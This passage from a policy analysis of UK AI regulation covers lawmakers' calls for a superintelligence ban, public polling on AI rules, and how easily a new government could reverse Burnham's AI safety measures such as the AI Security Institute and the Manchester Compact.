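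In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. The government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The signatories made up fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses, but they show that a minister who introduced a narrower bill could expect some votes from other parties.

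Several supporters of stronger rules are former ministers. Jonathan Berry was AI minister under Sunak, whose government had no immediate plans for an AI law. By December 2025 he wanted binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, and developers would have to test these models and equip them with off switches. Darren Jones left the government when Starmer did, and within two months was pressing Burnham to join the Finnish and Norwegian initiative on AI.

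It is hard to tell how far these people changed their minds. Ministers must defend government policy in public even if they disagree with it, so leaving office may only have let them say what they already thought. They may also have changed their views because AI advanced quickly in the meantime. Either way, a politician's enthusiasm for AI rules in opposition or on the back benches is a poor guide to what they would do as a minister. Peter Kyle's promises before the 2024 election are an example.

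### What the public thinks

In 2026 YouGov found that about a third of Britons rank AI among the things that could wipe out humanity. They don't necessarily think this is likely, or want any particular law to prevent it.

Majorities are larger in surveys about regulation. When YouGov polled more than 2,000 adults for ControlAI in January 2025, 87% supported making developers prove that their systems were safe before release, and 60% supported a ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI. ControlAI was campaigning for such measures, and a question about proving safety will attract support if it mentions no drawbacks. Support might be lower if respondents were told that British firms could get new models later than their competitors.

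The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked a less loaded question in late 2024. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 72% of about 3,500 people chose laws and regulation, up from 62% about two years earlier. Together, these surveys suggest that promising an AI law would not lose a party many votes, though it may not win many either, because people who want AI rules may still choose a party for its policies on immigration or the cost of living.

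### What a new government could reverse

A new prime minister could abandon most of Burnham's AI policy quickly, but strengthening it would take longer.

| Policy | On the first day | With money | With an Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Change its name, remit or department, or order its closure | Keep it running after March 2030 | Give it legal powers or protect it from closure |
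| Voluntary access to models | Stop asking companies for models | Pay for testers and computing | Make companies provide models |
| G20 commitments | Stop following the Manchester Compact and abolish the AI Cabinet Committee | Help other countries test models | Turn the guardrails into legal duties |

Closing the institute completely would take more than a day, because its staff are civil servants with rights to notice and redundancy pay. A government could more easily shrink it by cutting its budget, and would not have to announce any change of policy on AI safety. DSIT's spending plan for the institute ends in March 2030, about seven months after the last possible election date. Unless Burnham extends the plan first, a new chancellor will have to decide almost immediately how much the institute gets.

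Voluntary access is even easier to lose, because the companies and Washington can also end it. Hughes reported in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that Burnham's officials have threatened developers with legislation if they are not open about new models. This threat depends on companies believing the government would carry it out. A prime minister who had campaigned against AI regulation would be less convincing, even if they wanted the same access. A threat from Davey would be more credible, though he would still need Parliament to pass the law and could not overrule an American order.

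If G20 leaders adopt the Manchester Compact in November 2027, it could be up to 21 months old at the next election. A new British government could stop following it without a vote, but could not withdraw other countries' support. An election before the summit would do more damage, because the new prime minister would host the summit and could take the compact off the agenda. A new government could also immediately withdraw 10 Downing Street's offer of the institute's expertise to other countries.

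The new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will be somewhat better protected if it becomes law before the election, because removing it would then take another Act. But ministers are due to set the details through secondary legislation, so a later government could weaken the rules, or never write them, without changing the clause.

A government that wanted to do more could sign the Finnish declaration on its first day, but Davey's treaty would take years to negotiate. Before ratifying it, ministers would normally have to put it before Parliament for 21 sitting days, during which MPs could object. Enforcing a pause on companies in Britain would almost certainly need an Act too. In a hung parliament the Lords might feel freer to resist that bill, because the Salisbury convention protects promises in a winning party's manifesto and it is less clear what it protects when no party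 has a majority.
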